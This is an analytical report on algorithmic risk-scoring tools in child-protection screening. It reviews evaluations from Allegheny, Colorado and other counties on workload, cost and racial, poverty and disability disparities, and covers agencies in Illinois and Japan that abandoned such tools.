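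Grimon and Mills do not find this surprising. The score condenses a family's history, but the team still has to read that history to make sense of the new call. Teams usually spend only a short part of the meeting on the past and most of it on the new allegation, which the Colorado model does not use. If the score did save teams some work on the history, as Grimon and Mills propose, the teams seem to have spent that time on the rest of the case instead of finishing early.

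The comparison may make the tool look better than it is, because teams opened it for control families too. The time this took counts in both groups, but a county without the tool would not spend it. In Douglas County, the score could save even less time, because teams opened it only near the end of the discussion.

Small time savings are also hard to use. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a team has an hour for up to four referrals. Cutting each discussion from 15 minutes to 14 would leave four minutes, too few for another referral. To fit in a fifth, the team would have to cut every discussion to 12 minutes. A fifth discussion would help on busy days, when the lead supervisor decides the leftover referrals alone.

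Fewer repeat calls would also save screening time. Children in the Colorado control group averaged 2.16 re-referrals, and children in the score group averaged 0.10 fewer. Counting the first referral, that is about 3 percent fewer referrals, which would save as much time as taking 20 seconds off every discussion. But the 95 percent interval runs from 0.37 fewer re-referrals to 0.17 more, so there may be no saving.

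### What the tool costs

The Colorado tool cost $250,000 to develop and costs $15,000 a year to maintain, according to figures the developers gave Grimon and Mills. That makes $280,000 over two years. The county received 8,309 referrals in the 17 months of the trial, or about 11,700 in two years at the same rate, so the tool cost roughly $24 per referral.

If the score reliably saved each member of a five-person team one minute per referral, it would free 975 hours of staff time over two years (11,700 referrals × 5 / 60), at a cost of about $287 an hour. In later years, when only maintenance is left to pay for, the cost would drop to about $31 an hour. Even on this assumption, which is more generous than the trial's results, faster meetings are a poor reason to buy such a tool.

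Grimon and Mills base their financial case on preventing harm. They estimate that the score kept about 20 children out of the worst-off 1 percent on their harm index, and they count each of these as a prevented case of maltreatment. Earlier research put the lifetime cost of maltreatment at $250,000 or more per child, about a quarter of which falls on government. On these assumptions, the score saved society $5 million, including $1.25 million for government.

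The estimate of 20 children is shaky because it comes from a few dozen extreme cases, and children who stay out of the top 1 percent may still be maltreated. Still, at $62,500 in public savings per child, preventing five cases would cover the cost of the first two years. This calculation leaves out the time staff spend on training and on opening the tool, but including it is unlikely to change the result much. The tool is cheap if it prevents any serious harm, but most of the savings would come years later and in other budgets, such as special education, criminal justice and health insurance, so they would not reduce caseworkers' workload this year.

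### Did Allegheny investigate more children or fewer?

Allegheny County commissioned two evaluations from the same Stanford University researchers. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) examined the AFST's first version by comparing about 31,000 children on GPS referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. It excluded the four months in between, when the county scored only referrals involving a child it already had on record.

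The share of children screened in fell from 48.2 to 46.2 percent. After adjusting for differences in the children and households, the researchers estimated a fall of 3.05 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 6.5 to a rise of 0.4. Their table lists a p-value of 0.017, which is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero and implies a p-value of about 0.08. In their discussion, the researchers also treat the fall, equal to about 53 children a month, as not statistically significant.

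A comparison of averages ignores the direction in which the rate was already moving. To take account of that, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince fitted an interrupted time series, a model that looks for a break in a trend when a policy changes:

rate = β₀ + β₁t + β₂P₁ + β₃P₁t₁ + β₄P₂ + β₅P₂t₂ + e

Here t is the number of months since August 2013. P₁ switches from 0 to 1 at the end of 2014, when Pennsylvania changed its child-protection law, and P₂ does the same when the county fully introduced the AFST. The terms t₁ and t₂ count the months since each change, and e is the part of the rate that the model does not explain. β₄ measures any jump in the rate when the AFST was fully introduced, and β₅ measures any change in the monthly trend after that.

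The screen-in rate had been falling before the AFST, but largely stopped falling afterwards. The researchers give separate trends for Black and white children, who together make up about nine in ten of those referred. Before the AFST, the rate was falling by 0.67 points a month for Black children and 0.22 for white children, although the decline for white children could be due to chance. Afterwards, both rates were almost flat, changing by +0.01 and −0.03 points a month respectively.

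The average rate can fall after a county introduces a tool even if the tool has raised the rate relative to its earlier trend. In an invented example, the rate falls steadily from 52 to 45 percent over 18 months, the county introduces a tool, and the rate then stays at 46 percent for another 18 months. The average falls from 48.5 to 46 percent. But if the rate would otherwise have kept falling steadily to 38 percent, it would have averaged 41.5 percent in the second period, so the tool has raised the average by 4.5 percentage points.

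*Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) lists as its first key finding that the tool "did not lead to increases in the rate" of children screened in. This is correct for the averages, but it is the more reassuring reading of the results. The department wrote later in the summary that the tool largely halted a decline in that rate, and that nobody knows whether the decline would have continued.

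The department's explanation of the decline gives some reason to doubt that it would have continued without the tool. State law had widened the duty to report, so referrals rose and staff took up a smaller share of them. The same would happen at an agency with a fixed number of investigators, and if that was the cause, the share would have levelled off once referrals stopped growing, even without the tool.

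Caseworkers' workload depends on the number of investigations, which rose after the AFST was introduced. Based on the evaluation's totals, referrals rose from about 1,640 children a month to 1,890. At the rates above, the county investigated about 790 children a month before the AFST and 870 after it, an increase of roughly 10 percent. The department wrote that there was no "substantial increase in the number or proportion of children investigated", but investigators might consider 80 more children a month substantial. The extra work came from the growth in referrals, not from the score.

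A change in who took the calls also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Eleven screeners handled at least 350 referrals both before and after the AFST arrived, and their screen-in rate rose from 48.2 to 52.7 percent. Among the other screeners, it fell from 48.3 to 36.1 percent. The overall decline therefore came entirely from screeners who handled fewer than 350 referrals in at least one of the two periods, some of whom were probably new. They may have received different kinds of calls or worked differently, so the drop in the average is weak evidence of how the score affected experienced screeners' decisions.

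Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince do not regard extra investigations as a failure in themselves. The county's main aim was better decisions, and they point out that an agency might need more investigators to sustain them.

### The second Allegheny evaluation

Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, published in September 2023, summarizes the second evaluation. It compares the same starting period with October 2019 to March 2021, when the third version of the AFST was in use. This time the probability that staff screened in a GPS referral rose by 2 percentage points, a relative increase of 3.8 percent.

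The later period covered about 20,000 children in 17 months, or just under 1,200 a month, so a 2-point increase meant about 24 more children investigated each month. At the first evaluation's 1,900 children a month, it would have meant 38. The total number of investigations almost certainly fell, because referrals were down by more than a quarter, probably mostly because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which overlapped with much of the period.

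The 2-point rise is weak evidence about the score's effect. More than three years separate the two periods, during which the county replaced the model twice and changed other policies. The researchers used CPS referrals as a comparison group where they could, but they could not do this for the screen-in rate because the county investigates every CPS referral. They also changed their counting method, treating referrals within 14 days of each other as one episode. The 3-point fall in one evaluation and the 2-point rise in the other therefore do not necessarily conflict, since both are small enough that other changes could explain them.

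The evidence that the tool changed which children staff investigated is more convincing. Children with low scores became less likely to be investigated, and those with high scores became substantially more likely. The AFST's notices encourage this shift, and a general change in policy would not obviously produce it. The tool seems to have changed the mix of investigations more than their number.

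### What happened to the children whom staff screened out?

If the score helped staff close the right referrals, fewer of the children they screened out should be referred again. The first evaluation found no such improvement, as the share re-referred within 60 days went from 15.0 to 15.7 percent (p = 0.094). The researchers estimated that about 11 more children a month were re-referred after staff had closed their referrals, but this increase could also be due to chance. Counting re-referrals over six months gave similar results.

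The county and the researchers also described this result differently. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince wrote that accuracy for these children may have slightly decreased, and that a small improvement seen before the AFST was introduced had largely stopped. The department reported that re-referral rates stayed the same overall, with a slight rise among children aged 4 to 6. Both accounts suggest that the first version did not reduce missed cases in this group, as far as re-referrals can measure them. They also rule out much of a reduction in screeners' workload, because screeners have to assess another call each time a child is referred again.

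For the second evaluation, the researchers asked four questions about screened-out children, including how many were later removed from home. The county's summary lists the questions but does not answer them separately. It reports only that re-referrals within six months fell overall and in every risk group except the highest, while they rose for CPS referrals. The overall fall is encouraging, but it does not show that staff were closing safer cases, because it could have come mainly from children who did get an investigation.

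### How much work does each investigation bring?

An investigation that leads to months of services takes more staff time than one that ends with a closed file. In the first evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince measured the share of investigated children who either had a case opened for services or were referred again within 60 days. The adjusted share rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, about 24 more children a month. Investigators did not see the score, so the change probably reflects which families the screeners sent them.

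This measure mixes opened cases with re-referrals, so it does not show exactly how much service work was added. The gain also seems to have faded. In the time series, the rate jumped 10 points when the AFST was introduced, then fell by about half a point a month. The rate had already been falling before the AFST, though more slowly, and the difference between the two trends could be due to chance.

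The second evaluation found the opposite for opened cases alone. An investigated child's chance of having a case opened fell by 8 percentage points, or 20 percent, which implies a drop from about 40 to 32 percent. For every 1,000 children referred, the published figures imply about 526 investigations and 210 opened cases before the AFST, and 546 investigations and 175 opened cases afterward. Investigators had slightly more work, and the staff who provide services had less.

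The county does not attribute this saving to the score. Case openings after CPS referrals fell by 18.4 percent over the same period, so a wider change in policy or practice is the more likely cause. In Northampton, by contrast, the score led to more services and placements for the children at highest predicted risk. A tool that identifies more families in serious trouble can add work at later stages even if the number of investigations stays the same.

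### A county that could show scores only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan looked for a different kind of saving in a county where teams can close a referral, send it for a formal investigation, or choose a less formal track called Family Assessment Response. On both the formal and informal tracks, a caseworker meets the child and has up to 60 days to decide what to do. Only the formal track requires a finding on whether the abuse or neglect occurred, which can put a parent on the state register. Sending more families to the informal track would therefore spare them some intrusion and probably save some paperwork, but caseworkers would still have to meet each child.

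Because of a technical limit in the county's case-management system, teams that met in the morning could see scores and teams that met in the afternoon could not. According to the paper's abstract, the score lowered the screen-in rate for low-risk referrals and shifted some remaining cases to the informal track, but these effects were small and faded.

The planned method was a difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

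effect = (morning after − morning before) − (afternoon after − afternoon before)

Subtracting the afternoon change removes the effect of anything common to all teams, such as a new state rule. But because the timestamps were unreliable, the researchers had no morning and afternoon labels for the period before the tool arrived. They tried to compensate by adjusting for the supervisor and the date. They still describe the design as a difference-in-differences in their methods section, but say in their discussion of limitations that such an estimate is impossible.

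The missing labels matter because, once the tool was in use, morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both sessions. Without the earlier figures, nobody can tell how much of this gap existed before the tool was introduced.

The paper is also inconsistent about low-risk cases. According to the abstract and discussion, teams with the score screened in fewer of them. But the results section attributes a slight decrease in the overall screen-in rate to "increasing screening rates for very low and low risk referrals", which would raise the overall rate. The tables mostly support the abstract. After all adjustments, the screen-in rate when teams used the score was 9 percentage points lower for low-risk referrals and 2 points lower for very-low-risk ones, though the 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Teams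 chose whether to use the score, so the referrals for which they used it may have differed in other ways. Comparing referrals by whether a score was available avoids that problem and shows a drop of about 4 points for both groups, but these estimates are statistically uncertain.

The tables give less support to the claim about the informal track. In the simplest comparison, when teams did not use the score, 38.0 percent of referrals went to the informal track and 13.5 percent to the formal one. When teams used the score, 32.6 percent went to the informal track and 12.5 percent to the formal one. The informal track's share of all screened-in referrals therefore fell slightly, from 74 to 72 percent, contrary to the claim.

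In one version of the analysis, using the score did make low-risk referrals 16 points less likely to go to the formal track and 2 points more likely to go to the informal one. With all adjustments included, they were 1 point less likely to go to the formal track and 8 points less likely to go to the informal one. In the same adjusted version, very-low-risk referrals were 6 points more likely to get a formal investigation, which adds work.

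The study is reasonable evidence that the score did not greatly change the county's workload, since none of the analyses found a large overall effect. Its results are too fragile to show that the score spared low-risk families an investigation or moved them to a gentler one.

### Work that moves to other staff

Allegheny changed other parts of screening when it introduced the AFST, and some of those changes determined who did the work. Before a final decision, staff may carry out a field screen, which is a home visit to judge whether a family needs a full investigation. The county had required one for any household with a child under 7. It lowered the age to under 4 and extended the requirement to families with four or more uninvestigated referrals in two years and families with children taught at home or online. Staff could also ask for a field screen whenever they needed more information.

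The department reported an average of about 1,000 GPS referrals a month, with about 10 percent going to the unit that does field screens, or around 100 home visits a month. Families who are visited and then screened out count as not investigated. The screen-in rate therefore understates how many families staff visited, and a change in the field-screen rules can shift work into or out of the official figures.

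The results by age may show this. After adjustment, the screen-in rate for children aged 13 to 17 fell from 47.3 to 41.0 percent. The rate stayed at about 48 percent for those aged 4 to 6, who no longer got an automatic field screen. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince suggest that full investigations may have replaced field screens for some of these younger children. If so, a different team spent longer on those cases than a single home visit would have taken.

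Work also moved within the hotline office. Before the AFST, call screeners mainly collected information and supervisors decided how to act on it. Afterwards, screeners recommended a decision and entered it in the case system, while supervisors still made the final decision. The evaluations did not measure how long either group spent on these tasks, so the change may have saved supervisors time, added to the screeners' work, or both.

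Overriding the tool also takes work. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff followed the "mandatory screen-in" label 61 percent of the time. If they followed the later high-risk notice at the same rate, supervisors would have to write roughly 90 explanations a month for closing such cases (1,000 GPS referrals, 24 percent with the notice, 39 percent of those closed). The tool creates this new work, though the amount is modest for a record of why staff set aside a warning.

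In the Colorado trial, if teams spent extra effort on families with a score, they might have had less left for control families whose cases came up the same day. To check for this, Grimon and Mills compared days with many scored referrals to days with few. They found no sign that control families got shorter discussions, fewer investigations or worse outcomes on days with more scores, although the estimates are imprecise.

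### How a default rule changes the workload

The investigation rate in Colorado stayed at about 30 percent partly because nothing required staff to act on a high score. Grimon and Mills calculate that requiring an investigation for every child with a score of 20 would raise the rate by 6 percentage points. The county would then investigate about 360 of every 1,000 children referred instead of 300, a fifth more work for its investigators. They doubt that the extra investigations would prevent much harm once teams can see the score.

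Haim and Vaithianathan are more open to such rules, since the teams in their county made so little use of the score. They suggest that agencies could investigate every high-risk or very-high-risk referral by default, unless the team gives reasons for closing it. About 35 percent of the referrals that reached their teams fell into those two categories, and without a score, staff screened in about 41 percent of such cases.

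If teams never overrode the presumption, it would add about 20 percentage points to the county's screen-in rate (0.35 × 59). If they followed it 61 percent of the time, as Allegheny's staff followed the "mandatory" label, it would add about 7 points (0.35 × 20). An agency that adopts a rule like this would need more investigators or would have to stop investigating some lower-scoring families.

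## Does the score treat families differently by race, disability or poverty?

In Allegheny County, the model gives Black families high scores more often than other families, yet the racial gap in investigations was smaller after the county introduced it. Both can be true because a disparity can arise in scores (the model ranks one group higher), in decisions (staff investigate one group more often) or in outcomes (one group has more removals or injuries). Most of the evidence is about race. Much less is about poverty, and none of the studies discussed here measured how the score affects parents with disabilities.

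### How higher scores can go with a smaller gap

Suppose an agency receives referrals for 100 families from group A and 100 from group B. The model gives a high score to 30 families in group A and 20 in group B.

| Families investigated | A, before the tool | B, before the tool | A, with the tool | B, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 24 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 24 of 30 | 16 of 20 |
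| Others | 34 of 70 | 32 of 80 | 28 of 70 | 32 of 80 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 52 | 48 |

Before the tool, staff visit 80 percent of high-scoring families in group A but only half of those in group B, so families with the same score are treated differently. With the tool, staff visit 80 percent of high-scoring families and 40 percent of the rest in both groups. The gap falls from 16 visits to 4, although the scores are as unequal as before.

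The remaining gap comes entirely from the scores. Group A has ten more high-scoring families, and a high score raises the chance of a visit by 40 percentage points. Whether those four extra visits are fair depends on whether A's children are in more danger or their families just have longer records. If staff had previously been visiting half of each group regardless of family history, following these scores would have created the same four-visit gap.

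### Allegheny before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues did the most detailed study of race. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract to the county. They still work with the county on other projects and disclose interests in a data-analytics company.

The researchers used GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 and counted a referral as Black if it listed at least one Black child. About half of the referrals did, in a county where 13.5 percent of people are Black. Before the AFST, screeners took up Black referrals 10.9 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31 percent, after the tool arrived. Among referrals with similar allegations, children and risk scores, the gap started at 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1.

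The racial gap narrowed most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, where it fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. The county screens in most of these referrals by default, so the default rule probably explains much of the narrowing. Among 29 screeners who handled at least 20 referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, the gap also varied much less from one screener to another afterward.

The gap in removals also narrowed. Referrals of Black children had been 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and that gap shrank by 1.9 points. The researchers then adjusted for other changes in the county using CPS referrals, which the score cannot affect, and estimated that the gap shrank by 1.7 points. That estimate is less certain, with a 95 percent interval from a narrowing of 3.5 points to a widening of 0.1.

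A smaller gap would be a poor result if staff had achieved it by overlooking more Black children in danger. To check, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of apparent error, as shares of each group's GPS referrals:

| Apparent error | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
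| Investigated, no removal within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

In the study, missed cases fell by 22 percent for white referrals and 11 percent for Black referrals, but the drop was about three per 1,000 referrals in each group. After the change, Black referrals were still more than twice as likely to end in a missed case by this measure. The measure also relies on removals, so if courts and caseworkers remove Black children more readily, it will overstate the danger those children were in.

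### Did the tool cause the change?

In the first Allegheny evaluation, the screen-in rate was falling faster for Black children than for white children before the AFST was introduced, then levelled off for both. If those trends were real, the gap was already closing before the tool and stopped closing afterwards, so it is hard to credit the tool with narrowing it.

Rittenhouse and colleagues saw no consistent trend in the gap over their longer period before the launch, although they report that it was unusually small in the last full quarter. They also found that the overall gap dropped in the year of the launch and then grew again, while the reduction among high-scoring referrals lasted. The lasting reduction is better evidence for an effect, because a general change in attitudes could explain it only by acting mainly on the families covered by the default rule.

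The study also provides little evidence about the model now in use. The county introduced the third version in July 2019, and the data end that September. The researchers rescored older referrals with the third version to make the scores comparable, but for most of the period screeners saw scores from earlier versions.

The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), an advocacy group, argued that Pittsburgh was claiming success for narrowing the gap by drawing more white children into the system, when it should have been drawing in fewer children of colour. In the overall figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues, however, most of the narrowing came from lower rates for Black referrals. Before any adjustment, the screen-in rate fell by 4.0 percentage points for Black referrals and 0.7 points for white ones. In the shorter comparison from 2015, removals within three months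 fell by about 1.4 points for Black GPS referrals and rose by about 0.5 points for white ones.

The objection applies more to the high-scoring referrals, where investigations rose, and rose more for white families. Whether that is a fault depends on what the investigators found, and missed cases among these referrals fell for both groups.

### The county's own evaluation

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2023 summary, the second Allegheny evaluation found that the gap between Black and white children shrank by 32 percent for investigations, 92 percent for cases opened for services and 100 percent for removals within six months. Only the change in case openings was statistically significant, so the data do not rule out that the gaps in investigations and removals stayed the same.

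The score also has the least direct influence on case openings, because the investigators who decide whether to open a case do not see it. The gap for CPS referrals shrank by 15 percent over the same period, so a general change in practice probably explains only part of the 92 percent reduction. The score may have changed which families reached the investigators, or the county may have changed how it handled GPS cases specifically.

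The department compared these results with early versions of the Rittenhouse and Colorado studies and saw "striking alignment". It also called the Rittenhouse study independent, although the two developers helped write it. Later versions of both studies make more cautious claims. The department's table lists a 73 percent reduction in the removal gap for the Rittenhouse study, but that study's final estimate is about half. The table also marks the Colorado reductions in investigations and hospital visits as statistically significant, but in a later version of that study the overall change in investigations is not.

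### Results from other counties

The Colorado trial used random assignment but included few Black children. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills measured later hospital visits for 3,431 children, of whom 142 were Black. Without the score, Black children's harm index was 0.37 standard deviations higher than other children's. The score reduced this gap by an estimated 0.23 standard deviations, but the standard error was 0.38, so the gap could have grown. The gaps for Hispanic children, girls and children in families receiving food benefits also shrank, but none of the four changes was statistically significant.

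Separate tests of the four gaps gave p-values from 0.15 to 0.55, but Grimon and Mills report strong evidence, with a joint p-value below 0.001, that at least one gap changed. These results are hard to reconcile, because four independent tests with such p-values would give a joint p-value of about 0.22. That calculation is only a guide because the groups overlap, but the joint test is still a weak basis for saying that the score reduced inequality in harm.

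Among children with below-median scores, teams that could not see the score investigated about 69 percent of Black children and 27 percent of others. When teams could see the score, the figures were about 32 and 30 percent. A low score may have reassured teams that would otherwise have investigated. But some of these comparisons rest on as few as 23 children, and the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which used the full 1-to-20 scale, showed a smaller change that could be due to chance. Across all scores, the gap between Black children and others fell from about 20 percentage points to 7, a change that was not statistically significant.

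The score led to more foster-care placements in Northampton, but Baron and colleagues found no sign of wider racial disparities. This is reassuring, though weaker than the narrowing reported in Allegheny, because the Northampton trial may have been too small to detect a modest change in the gap.

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) is a much larger study with more mixed results. It used more than a million investigations in 121 US counties to estimate the effects of adopting predictive risk models. After adoption, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children, but more often for poorer children and those at high risk. Later confirmed maltreatment did not fall, and the effects differed between counties.

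Confirmation is a judgement the agency makes after screening, so fewer confirmations could mean fairer decisions or more maltreatment that investigators failed to establish. Still, the results are a reason not to treat race and poverty as one problem, because a tool could narrow the racial gap while directing more attention to poor families of every race.

### The model without the staff

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked in 2022 what would have happened in Allegheny if the county had followed the first version's scores automatically. After they published, the county told them that its own analysis used different data, with fewer errors in identifying individual children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) redid the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, and the table shows the corrected results.

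| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Model alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Following the model alone would have produced a gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children more than twice as large as the one staff produced when using the model. The comparison is slightly unfair because the model alone would also have led to more investigations overall, covering about 59 percent of Black and white children together, against 47 percent under staff. But a stricter rule would still have left a gap. If the county had investigated only children with the "mandatory screen-in" label, it would have investigated 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

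Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the exercise is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair objection to treating the 17.9 points as the tool's effect, but the result is still relevant because the disparity in scores matters more as an agency ties decisions more closely to the score. The default screen-in rule already ties some decisions to the score.

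The table also shows that the gap was only 0.7 points smaller when staff used the tool than before they had it. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger reduction using more years of data and counting referrals instead of children, so the size of the improvement depends on the years covered and the unit counted.

Correcting the data also reversed the finding that the model alone was more accurate than staff with the tool. In the original analysis, the model's accuracy was 51.0 percent and the staff's was 46.5 percent. After the correction, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 percent, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

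Grimon and Mills made a similar comparison in Colorado with a newer model. They calculated that investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff chose without the score. They found no sign that the extra investigations would have reduced harm in those groups. Staff who could see the score produced smaller gaps than the model alone would have, although some estimates are imprecise.

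### Objections to the design

Marissa Gerchick and colleagues audited the AFST using training data, model weights and three months of live scores that the county supplied. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, they argue that the developers made policy decisions that appeared technical. For example, the developers themselves called a threshold for choosing the first version's features "rather arbitrary". The second version replaced that method with LASSO, so this criticism applies only to the first version, but others apply to later ones.

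One practice is to give a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. The auditors imagine a referral about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings who score 10 and 18. The screener would see a high-risk notice even though the child the caller was worried about has a low score. Under this rule, 33 percent of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households.

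Family size probably contributes to that difference. If each child independently had a 15 percent chance of scoring 18 or more, the chance of the notice would be 15 percent for a one-child household and 39 percent (1 − 0.85³) for a three-child household. Siblings tend to have similar scores, so the real increase is smaller. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that referrals involving Black children tend to list more children, and more young ones, so the rule is likely to raise Black families' scores more.

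The county can reasonably answer that it has to assess every child on a referral, not only the one the caller named. That justifies scoring all the children, but it does not require showing staff only the highest score.

The auditors also object that families cannot escape some features, such as the mother's age when her child was born, however well the family is doing. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which worked on the audit with the ACLU, quotes the team's conclusion that such predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families (HRDAG, 2023). This is true of some features, but many others count events only within the past few months or years, so part of a family's score can fade. How much fades depends on the weights and may differ a great deal between families.

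The ACLU says the auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. But the county had commissioned an ethical analysis before the launch. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools.

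### Do the records over-represent poor families?

Much of the data in these models comes from services that poor people use more. Critics fear that this can automate discrimination by income as well as race and disability, Fortune (2023) reported. Suppose two parents have the same drug problem, but one goes to a publicly funded clinic and the other pays for private treatment. A county database may record only the first parent's treatment. A model that uses such records would then give the poorer parent a higher score for having sought help, while the richer parent's score would not reflect the same drug problem.

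The second version of the AFST dropped public-benefit records, but its score may still reflect poverty. It still used whether Medicaid had paid for a child's birth, which is close to a direct measure of low income. Jail and child-protection records may also indicate low income, though less directly.

The developers argue that poverty is also related to actual danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research linking low income to maltreatment, including recent studies suggesting that low income is a cause. They also cite studies in which racial gaps in referrals and foster care shrank, and sometimes reversed, once researchers accounted for income. On this view, higher scores for poorer families may reflect a real difference in risk.

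Even so, the difference in scores could be larger than the difference in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study in which calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for up to 19 percent of that difference. A model trained on removals can learn such a bias through features correlated with race, and the same could happen with poverty. Testing the model against later removals would not reveal the bias, because the same bias in those removals would make the scores look accurate. Hospital records are a better check, but they too depend on which families seek care and where.

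An agency also needs more than an accurate score to decide what to do for a poor family with a high score. If the main danger is an unheated flat, money for heating may help more than an investigation, but the score cannot distinguish a family that needs money from one that needs investigating.

### Disability and the Justice Department

The objection about disability is mainly about behavioural-health records. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both the ACLU and HRDAG, notes in its summary of the audit that these records often reveal whether a parent has a disability. A parent who gets treatment for a mental illness could therefore receive a higher score than one with the same illness and no treatment. The AFST's second version dropped most of these records, which weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. Rittenhouse and colleagues list "other county systems" among the third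 version's sources, which is too broad to show whether any behavioural-health data remain.

In October 2022, Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, filed a complaint with the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. According to Fortune, the complaint raised concerns about how the AFST assesses a family's risk. HRDAG wrote in March 2023 that the department and the ACLU had become concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. Neither Fortune nor HRDAG reports a decision for or against the county, so the department's interest doesn't show whether the tool discriminated.

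## Why have some agencies dropped their models?

Agencies that dropped a model, or stopped one before launch, have mostly said that its scores were wrong, that it did not fit new procedures or that it brought no clear benefit. Public objections also played a part, especially where families did not know that officials were scoring them. Illinois and Oregon withdrew tools that were already in use. The London borough of Hackney and Japan's national government stopped after tests, and plans in New Zealand and Denmark ended at an earlier stage. None of these agencies appears to have published a measurement of whether children came to more or less harm with the tool than without it.

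### Thousands of near-certain warnings in Illinois

Illinois's child-welfare department ended its $366,000 Rapid Safety Feedback programme in December 2017. The department's director, Beverly Walker, said that it "didn't seem to be predicting much", the Associated Press (2017) reported. The programme scored children from 1 to 100 after someone alleged abuse. Two Florida firms, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner Mindshare Technology, produced the scores from the state's electronic case files, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*.

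The Tribune found that the program had given 4,100 children a 90 percent probability of death or serious injury, and 369 children a 100 percent probability. According to Gizmodo's summary of those findings, the program had not flagged two children under the age of two who died after repeated allegations. If the 90 percent figures had been real probabilities, about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or been badly hurt. Eckerd later said it regretted wording that implied it could predict how likely harm was, according to the Associated Press' *Illinois child welfare to end use of predictive program*. A score out of 100 is easy to misread as a percentage, and Allegheny's scale of 1 to 20 has the advantage of making that mistake less likely.

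Eckerd Connects defended the model and blamed errors in the data the department had supplied. The department's next steps suggest that its records were part of the problem. It set out to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and considered asking for a law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations longer.

Two missed deaths do not show that the ranking was poor, because any model will miss some cases of such a rare outcome. The department could have tested the ranking more fairly by checking how many of all the children who died or were badly hurt had scores near the top. But it didn't need that test to know that the warnings were unusable, because staff cannot treat 4,100 children as almost certain to die or be maimed.

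### Japan's test against senior staff

Japan's Children and Families Agency planned a tool for child guidance centres, the local offices that decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. Kishimoto and Kudo (2025), in *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment*, put the cost at about 1 billion yen from 2021. The developers trained the model on roughly 5,000 past cases. Staff would enter 91 items about a child and get one score from 0 to 100 for the need for custody and another for the chance of further abuse.

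In autumn 2024, ten centres ran 100 past cases through the tool, and senior staff judged the scores. The results are in Nomura Research Institute's *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (2025), a study of how the centres should use digital technology.

| Senior staff's verdict | Custody score | Score for further abuse |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
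| Range too wide to be useful | 8 | 3 |
| Could not judge | 1 | 5 |

The form caused many of the errors. Staff could record that a child had an injury but not how bad it was, so a graze was recorded the same way as a set of old and new bruises. The form had no box for a child's fear of a parent, or for grandparents who could take the child in. An expert panel decided to postpone the national launch. The study concluded that more training data or a better algorithm would not make the tool accurate enough, because the form did not capture the information the tool needed.

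The test measured whether the tool agreed with staff, though, not whether it was accurate. If a tool scores a child higher than staff would, the score may be wrong or staff may have missed something, and this test counted both as errors. A tool that matched staff every time would have given the centres no new information. The specific complaints are more convincing than the totals, because severe weight loss from neglect plainly matters and the form had no suitable place to record it.

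For a launch, the agency also required that no high-risk case, however rare, could get a low score. No model discussed here could meet that standard, and neither could unaided staff. The centres did not have to show that their existing decisions met it.

Time was a smaller obstacle. Staff mostly thought they could fill in the form during their usual emergency meetings, though not in the most urgent cases. But an earlier time study had found that enquiries and paperwork took between 31 and 60 percent of caseworkers' time in the groups it followed, so the study recommended software that transcribes and summarises interviews instead. The Children and Families Agency has since invited bids to put AI tools into centres nationwide (*Notice of Procurement*, 2026). A model that ranks risk remains possible in the longer term, and would probably learn from written case notes.

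### Families who did not know

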